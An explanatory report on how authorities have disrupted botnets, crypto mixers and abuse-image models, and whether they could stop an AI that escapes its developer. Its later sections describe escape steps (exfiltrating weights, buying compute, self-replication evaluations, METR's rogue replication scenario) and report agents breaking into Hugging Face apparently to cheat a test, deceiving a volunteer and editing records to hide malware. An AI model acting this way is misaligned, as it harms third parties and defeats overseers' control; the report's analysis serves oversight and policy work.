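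The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. The bureau had identified more than 700,000 infected machines. It seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. Microsoft noticed a small new Qakbot campaign that December. In May 2025, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with leading the group behind Qakbot and alleged that he had moved on to other ways of breaking into companies.

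Conficker, a worm from 2008, spread by itself to millions of Windows computers. Every day it generated a list of web addresses, at first 250 and later 50,000, where its operators might have left instructions. A coalition of technology companies and internet registries blocked or registered the addresses in advance. This cut off the operators, who abandoned the botnet, but the worm stayed on the machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million computers still infected six years later. They compared 62 countries and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

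#### The operations of 2026

European and North American police run repeated takedowns under the name Operation Endgame. The June 2026 round targeted 326 servers and 142 domains used by three malware groups, and authorities froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*. Two of the targets, Amadey and StealC, infect computers and steal passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that Microsoft cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers. Microsoft had linked the two programs to over 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May, so the operation may have freed only a small share of the infected computers.

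The Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* notes that police announced no arrests in the June round. They had to target StealC again in November. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that they took down 102 StealC servers, in a round that covered 235 servers and 257 domains. StealC's operators had either rebuilt within five months or kept servers that the first operation missed.

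Sality was a harder target because its infected machines passed instructions to one another without a central server. It once gave its operator access to as many as a million machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that authorities redirected its traffic on 31 August 2026 and made the operator's command channel unusable. Europol had supported work against it since 2017. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the operator will recover.

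### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw the money to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The program runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change or stop it.

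The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally use it. GitHub removed its code, the public website went offline, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked access. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions.

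The program itself kept running, and some users came back. It took in nearly $2 billion in the first half of 2024, well above its total for 2023, although rising cryptocurrency prices account for part of the increase. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that a program nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

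Prosecutors had more success with the developers. A Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison in 2024. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Early in 2026, prosecutors asked for an October retrial on those two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction.

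CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes a post in which Storm complains that he faces prison for "a protocol I don't control". His lack of control may help him in court, but it also means that imprisoning him would not stop the program. The prosecutions can still punish its developers and may deter others from writing similar software.

### AI models adapted to produce abuse images

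Offenders already use open-weight models to make sexual images of children. They fine-tune an ordinary image model on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

British police can already prosecute people for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the law to realistic computer-made pictures in 1994. In October 2024, a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to make abuse images from photographs of real children and selling those images. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against users of a site where a Danish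 man distributed AI-made images. The users had accounts and had made small payments, which investigators could trace.

The models themselves were legal. In February 2025, the British government announced in the Home Office's *Britain's leading the way protecting children from online predators* that it would be the first in the world to ban AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer such a tool, punishable by up to five years in prison. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models to produce this material and will not criminalise AI developers.

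The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the government is bringing it into force in stages, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. On 25 August, more than 18 months after the announcement, the official online text still listed section 72 as not in force. Ministers can bring it into force by regulation at any time, but until they do, police cannot charge anyone under it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on separate offences for tools that create fake intimate images. European Union lawmakers were still debating a ban when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and helps remove abuse images, published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*.

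Police in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences of all kinds, according to a Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*. The figure does not separate out cases involving AI.

The amount of known material has grown quickly. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure total production. But the IWF also says that open video models became much more widely available during 2025. A ban on adapted versions will not remove the ordinary models that offenders start from.

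### What explains the results?

In these cases, police seem to succeed when they can reach a central server, a flow of money or a named person, and the amount of effort seems to matter less. The table compares the targets.

| Target | Central servers | People within reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | None | The author | None on PGP itself |
| Napster | Yes | The company | Closed, but piracy moved elsewhere |
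| BitTorrent | Only the sites that list files | Site owners and users | Some shift to legal services |
| Emotet | Yes | Few | Returned after ten months, smaller |
| Qakbot | Yes | None at first | Small return within four months |
| Conficker | Web addresses only | None at first | Operators lost control, infections lasted years |
| Tornado Cash | None | Developers | Use fell by two-thirds in a month, then partly recovered |
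| Adapted image models | None | Sellers and users | Known abuse material still increasing |

A service's dependence on servers explains quite well how quickly an authority can stop it, but much less about whether it stays stopped. Emotet's operators lost their servers and built new ones, and StealC's operators seem to have done the same. Closing Napster permanently did not end the demand for free music.

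The best measurements come from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's site or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to the largest of these services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned under new names after a median of one day, but with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on attacks.

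Earlier research reached similar conclusions. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the FBI's seizure of 15 such sites in December 2018 and found no significant reduction in the attacks that reached victims. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) describes a study of action against spam in which most effects had become minimal after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when takedowns included a seizure.

#### Does more effort help?

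From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for denial-of-service attack services that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and that the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks elsewhere continued to increase. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Many customers of these services are teenagers who don't know they are breaking the law, so a warning probably deters them much more easily than it would professional criminals.

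But effort does matter in some cases. A lack of obvious weak points can slow an operation without making it impossible. Sality had no central server, yet the authorities cut off its operator after years of work and cooperation across several countries.

#### People and money

Bitcoin Fog mixed cryptocurrency, as Tornado Cash does, but it depended on one man, Roman Sterlingov, to run it. Police arrested him in 2021, and an appeals court has upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Storm's arrest did not stop Tornado Cash because it did not depend on him.

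Cutting off payments can also hurt a service, at least temporarily. When PayPal closed accounts linked to denial-of-service sites in 2017, the sites' revenue fell significantly, according to Vu and colleagues, but the operators switched to cryptocurrency. The Tornado Cash sanctions worked similarly, by making ordinary companies refuse to deal with the program. Both measures affected casual users more than people willing to find a workaround.

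The pattern therefore holds in part. Reliance on central servers, payments and identifiable people predicts the result better than effort alone, but mostly for a particular service. The fate of the wider activity depends on how many people want it and how easily they can switch. Lawful users also matter, and open-weight models have a great many. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption and helped to end the controls on it, whereas Emotet had no lawful users to defend it.

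These conclusions come from a small number of well-known cases. Police also tend to choose targets they think they can reach, so servers and named suspects may look more decisive than they are. There is also no common measure of effort across the cases.

### How AI differs from earlier software

By these standards, a hosting provider is an easier target than the model it runs, because a court can order the company to stop, as one did with Napster. A downloaded model is much more like PGP. Some of the ways AI differs from this older software help the authorities.

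PGP and BitTorrent ran on ordinary home computers. The largest open-weight models need more powerful hardware, so most individual users leave records with a company that rents out chips or hosts the model. Police had no such company to get records from with PGP, and they don't have one for small models that run on a laptop or image generators that run on a gaming computer.

Some AI models are so large that they are awkward to share. A song on Napster took up about 4 megabytes. Kimi K3 is as large as 390,000 such songs, so relatively few volunteers will store and distribute it. But a model that fits on a laptop can be about the size of a film, and BitTorrent users often exchange files that large.

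An adapted version may need even less space, because people often save the results of fine-tuning as an add-on file, perhaps tens or hundreds of megabytes, that works with the original model. The police would then have to find the add-on, while the much larger original remained legal and widely available.

Police also can't remove a model the way the FBI removed Qakbot. The malware regularly contacted a server and ran the commands it received, so the FBI could send it a command to uninstall itself. A file of model weights doesn't contact a server or run commands, so officers would have to seize the computer, break into it remotely or persuade its owner to delete the file.

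Models go out of date, whereas a copied film is just as enjoyable ten years later. This is the difference that should help governments most, since preventing the release of one dangerous model may achieve more than preventing the release of one film.

But an old model becomes less useful for hacking only as fast as people fix the flaws it can exploit, and Conficker suggests this will be slow. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the worm first exploited before the worm appeared, yet infections lasted for years. AI may help programmers write patches faster, but the owners of vulnerable computers still have to install them. The ageing of models offers even less protection against abuse images, because an offender whose model already produces what he wants can keep using it indefinitely.

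## Could the authorities shut down an AI that has escaped its developer?

After police disabled the botnet Emotet, criminals had to rebuild it. An AI agent that escaped its developer might rebuild itself by finding new machines, copying its files to them and restarting there. Nobody has publicly documented an AI that copied itself out of its developer's systems and kept itself running. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, still running on the company's computers, broke into another company's systems without permission. The response to that break-in gives some idea of how an escape might go.

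### What a runaway model would need

An escaped model would need a copy of its weights outside its developer's control. For a closed model, this means getting a very large file past the developer's security. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and a developer can watch for transfers of that size. An agent that runs on an open-weight model could download the weights instead.

The copy would also need computing power. The Conficker worm could run on any unpatched Windows computer, but a leading model needs a server that costs tens of thousands of pounds a month to rent. The agent would have to earn that money, steal it, or break into a server that somebody else was paying for. It would also have to survive being cut off by a hosting company, perhaps by storing spare copies elsewhere with a program to restart them.

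The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations with tasks such as passing a know-your-customer check and buying compute from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

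The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the AI Security Institute thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. To escape, a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there, the abilities that matter most once someone is trying to shut them down.

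If a model has a 60% chance of success at each of four stages (getting its weights out, getting compute, copying itself over and staying there), its chance of completing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 75%. This is only an illustration, because 60% is an average over different tasks and real attempts are not independent, since a failed attempt may alert the developer, who can then prevent the rest.

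Some researchers have reported higher success rates on easier tests. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that an open-weight model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90%. But the models already had access to their own files and did not have to pay for a machine or hide from anyone.

The results from 2025 are probably out of date. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet to test their hacking ability. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that one agent invented several people and used them to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project. When someone pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent that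 can do this may also be able to fool a cloud company's identity check, though the test did not measure self-replication.

### Could the copies multiply?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes what might follow an escape. In its scenario, AI agents get hold of a model's weights, make money, and buy chips to run more agents. They spread over many small, hidden groups of machines, so that no single raid stops them. METR found no decisive barrier to this, and thought the agents might eventually do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

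One source of money METR considered is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses to this fraud in 2023. If AI agents took 1% of that, or $29 million a year, they could rent about 66 eight-chip servers around the clock at Cruz's figure of $50 an hour per server. Each server could run many agents at once.

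The faster the copies spread, the more of them the authorities would have to remove to make their number fall. If the number doubled every month, they would have to remove more than half each month. If it doubled every six months, removing about 11% a month would be enough. Reducing the number is much easier than deleting every copy of a published model, but the remaining copies could multiply again as soon as the authorities turned to something else.

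The weakest step in METR's argument is the assumption that agents could keep making money as they spread. They would compete with human criminals who can use equally good models and who also have bank accounts, identity papers and friends to collect the cash. Every fraud also creates a victim and a payment that police can trace. A small network might stay hidden for a long time, but it would have to attract more attention to grow. METR's analysis is mainly about what agents could do, so it gives little reason to expect that a particular model would try.

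### How the Hugging Face attack ended

The July attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test.

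The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from the blogger Philipp Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and take it offline |
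| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert about its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the main model's family and locked the weights away |
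| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible, and nine more days to shut down the last version of a model that had never left the company's computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

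It is uncertain what ended the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Their inquiry also had limits. The three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools to read most of the records. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates in the table depend largely on OpenAI's own account.

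#### What the police did

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But no police force or other public authority is publicly known to have helped identify or stop the agents. Hugging Face removed them from its systems, and OpenAI identified the agents as the attackers after its staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys in the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

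Police can't usually count on a call from the attacker's owner. They might have managed without one here, because Hugging Face's evidence included the address of one of OpenAI's systems. Police could then have sought a court order to OpenAI, though they probably wouldn't have got it within a week. If the agents had been working from machines rented under false names, the address would have been a much weaker lead.

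#### The Medicare portal

In another case, the government found out much later. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in. By then, a government can still investigate and perhaps punish the company, but it is too late to contain the agents.

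The two cases seem fairly typical. Transformer found that detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, in the incidents known by early August, including some involving Anthropic's models.

#### Faster shutdowns

Since then, OpenAI has given staff on duty 30 minutes to show that a severe alarm from its monitoring system is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

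An incident on 20 September was an early test of the changes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people stepped in.

Reacting within two hours is far better than taking a week, but it could still be too slow if an agent had access to its own weights. At ten gigabits per second, a modest speed for a data centre, a file the size of Kimi K3 takes about 21 minutes to transfer. Limits on outgoing traffic may therefore be more useful than a quick reaction, because they can make the transfer take days.

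### If the copies were on other people's machines

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers that ran the model. If copies of the model were scattered across other companies' computers, OpenAI could only tell the authorities what to look for. The authorities would have to find those companies, in several countries, and get them all to act at about the same time. Some of the companies might not know that anyone had broken into their servers. In August 2026 the authorities cut off the operator of Sality, a botnet with no central server, after years of work.

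Because a leading model is so large, it runs well only on powerful chips with very fast connections between them. Investigators could therefore ignore nearly all of the world's computers and concentrate on data centres. A cloud company could also search its disks for a file identical to the stolen weights. But changing a single number in the file would defeat this search, and a company can't search a disk that its customer has encrypted. Smaller models would be harder to find because they can run on many more machines.

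#### Who is attacking?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, but did not know at first who was responsible. They favoured different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

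This problem seems realistic, since Hugging Face could not name its attacker either. A government that wrongly blamed China might retaliate and lose the help of Chinese cloud companies, which it would need to shut down copies of the AI there.

Many participants in the exercise thought that the government's current abilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues attribute this pessimism to how far the agents had already spread when the exercise began. The exercise therefore suggests that a late response would probably fail, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to spread that far. The participants wanted better tools for analysing attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan before any crisis.

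#### Turning off the internet

If an AI had copied itself very widely, stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet, as Vox explains in an article on the work of Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND. In a paper from November 2025, Vermeer examined three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect:

- exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics
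- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options" like these as though they were viable. The nuclear option is the easiest to reject. In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Enough explosions to cover the world's data centres would also damage power grids and hospitals, and another nuclear state might mistake them for the start of a war.

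Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders. Egypt cut off nearly all access for five days in January 2011 by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown directly cost about $90 million. The United States has thousands of separate networks and no switch that controls them all. A global shutdown would also have to reach many networks in countries that might refuse.

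An internet shutdown would have far worse side effects today than it did in Egypt in 2011, because card payments, deliveries and much hospital work now depend on the internet. The people responding to the escaped AI would depend on it too. When an error disconnected Facebook from the internet for about six hours in 2021, its engineers struggled to get into the buildings and systems they needed to fix the problem. Investigators tracking an AI could likewise lose contact with the companies whose help they needed.

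The biggest problem with an internet shutdown is that disconnecting a computer doesn't switch it off. A copy of the model could keep running inside its data centre, and copies on disks would still be there when the connection returned. The delay would help only if somebody used it to find and erase the copies.

Using a second AI to track down and stop the escaped one would do less damage if it worked. But the second AI would have to enter computers around the world without their owners' permission, and a mistake in its design could leave the authorities with both AIs to stop.

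Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures that seem much more promising for an AI that has only recently escaped. If investigators knew which data centres it was using, they could ask the owners to disconnect those sites or turn off the power. This would disrupt the sites' other customers, but not a whole country. It would depend on finding the copies while there were still few of them, so tracking the AI early matters more than having a drastic way to contain it.

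### Learning about incidents early

The British government already funds some tracking of this kind through UK AISI. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has collected reports of misbehaving AI systems since November 2025. It relies on incidents that people describe on the social network X. PhoneArena (2026), summarising an article in *The Guardian*, reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far.

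The increase may be less dramatic than it sounds. A total of 1,600 over seven months averages about 230 a month, so July was busier than usual, but June must have been unusually quiet. News of the Hugging Face attack may also have made people more likely to post about their experiences. But many incidents never appear on X, so the true number could be much higher.

The observatory can show which kinds of misbehaviour are becoming common. It is less suited to finding an escaped AI, because most of its reports come from people who were using the system when it misbehaved, and a hidden copy on a rented server has no such user. The observatory also has no power to stop anything. The centre has called for a law requiring companies to report incidents and for emergency powers to restrict AI services.

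### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state argues that the company's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair business practices, partly because OpenAI had misled people about its safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety.

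According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also includes the access to Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

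OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. It also says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The suit is mainly meant to punish OpenAI and deter other developers from carelessness. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack, they would owe up to $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

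A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the money, because it could help contain future agents before they escape. California can seek one because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and admitted that the agents were its own. If a small group abroad released an agent and said nothing, the state would have to identify the group before it could sue.

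## Who has the authority today, and what does the law forbid?

Most authorities that wanted to stop a dangerous AI would have to rely on general laws, as California did in its case against OpenAI. The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all have officials who deal with AI risks, but none has an agency whose main job is to find and shut down AI systems built without permission. In most cases, people don't need permission to build one.

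### The American task forces

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The president ordered the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two new federal bodies with "Super Intelligence" in their names therefore deal with AI in general, not just machines smarter than people.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* describes it as a group of officials who coordinate the government's approach to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three others, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. It has 120 days to send the president recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

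MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton as saying that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". The Force's first public case shows that it is far from filling that role. Anthropic had found that, during tests, its agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department and a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. The Force responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. But the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out that the Force's statement named no penalty for companies that don't.

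According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches. This suggests that the Force cannot already require them to do so. Its members run agencies with real powers, so it may get results by persuading them to act. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained in October that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have".

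The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is closer to ordinary policing, because its members include the FBI and the department's criminal and national security divisions. The attorney general created it in a memo on 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reproduces part of the announcement, in which the department says the task force will safeguard critical AI technologies and prosecute people who use them unlawfully.

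According to the memo, the department's targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the six functions that the memo gives the task force. They include organising the department's cases, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors, but none is a new power to search, seize or shut down anything. The task force can therefore help to pursue crimes that people commit with AI, but it can't pursue an AI system just because nobody authorised it.

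A statement by Stephen Weiss, who helps lead the task force, suggests a wider role. He said the department should make sure companies have strong internal controls "so that SI technology behaves as intended". The department can press companies to do this by treating those with good controls more leniently, but that has little effect on a hacker with no company.

ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force also absorbed the staff and open cases of an earlier one. The earlier group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to the memo that Lee (2026) quotes. The same body may therefore prosecute AI crime and sue states that try to regulate AI companies.

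#### Why nothing is "unauthorised"

No federal law requires a developer to get a licence before training or publishing a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to the models with the most advanced hacking abilities before trusted partners receive them. That section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to have Fable 5 suspended. Neither task force holds that power, which is the most drastic the federal government has used over a model so far.

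The June order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended to gain access without permission. The law fits a criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital, but it is much harder to apply if agents attack on their own, as OpenAI's apparently did at Hugging Face. Clayton says of such cases, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A civil court could agree, since carelessness is often enough for damages, but a hacking conviction would probably require proof of intent.

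### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office has clearer powers over the models themselves. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can test the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and bring in independent experts. The Commission can then require the developer to follow the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

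The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A group with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million, but the Commission would struggle to collect the fine from people who had no money or whose names it didn't know.

Open-weight developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare most of the usual technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't cover models that the Act treats as a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that limit commercial use or the number of users. Moonshot wants a share of what other companies earn from hosting Kimi K3, so its licence may not qualify either.

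The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless the open-source relief applies. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the office can't send inspectors to Beijing. The office's main threat is to bar the developer from the EU market, which would matter to Moonshot but not to an anonymous programmer who gives a model away.

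Secret projects are a larger gap. The duties generally begin when a developer supplies a model in the course of business, and the Act exempts models made only for scientific research. A criminal gang that trains a model for its own use, or a laboratory that never offers its model to anyone else, may therefore have no obligations to the AI Office. The national police could still investigate the gang's crimes, but the AI Act wouldn't help them find the model.

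### Britain and China

Britain divides the technical knowledge and the legal powers between different bodies. The AI Security Institute can find out what a model can do, but it can't make a developer hand one over. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. If it decides a model is too dangerous, it can warn ministers and publish its findings, but it can't order the developer to withdraw the model or pay a fine.

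By contrast, the police, who have a new AI threat hub, can arrest suspects, search homes with a warrant and demand records from companies, but only if they suspect a crime. Training a powerful model at home or owning one is not a crime in Britain. The hub may help officers recognise crimes that involve AI, and the institute could tell them what a seized model can do, but neither body can search for powerful models in general and shut them down.

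China's registration requirement looks more like the system in *Neuromancer*. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should show that their model refuses at least 95% of the test questions it shouldn't answer. Many kinds of forbidden content are political, such as calls to overthrow the state.

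China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It can order a service in China to stop and have a foreign one blocked, but the rules exempt research and other uses that don't offer a service to the public. The register therefore covers companies that offer AI to Chinese users but contains little information about who has downloaded a model, and it doesn't include a hacker in Shanghai who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

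The table compares these bodies.

| Authority | Can demand | Can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Nothing with a known penalty | Nothing on its own | Coordinates other agencies |
| US Justice Department task force | Evidence, through its members' ordinary powers | Criminal activity, with court orders | Needs a crime or another breach of the law |
| EU AI Office | Documents and access to models | Supply of a model in the EU | Private and research models |
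| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on voluntary access |
| UK police | Records, devices and passwords | Criminal activity | Need to suspect a crime |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments | Public services in China | Private use of downloaded models |

### Are weights a form of speech?

A government that wanted to ban the publication of dangerous weights would first have to deal with constitutional limits. These are strictest in the United States, where courts have applied the First Amendment's protection of speech to computer code.

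In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it, and he sued. A federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in 1999. The majority held that source code (the text of a program as people write and read it) counts as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It found that the licence rules were a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, and gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not a binding precedent.

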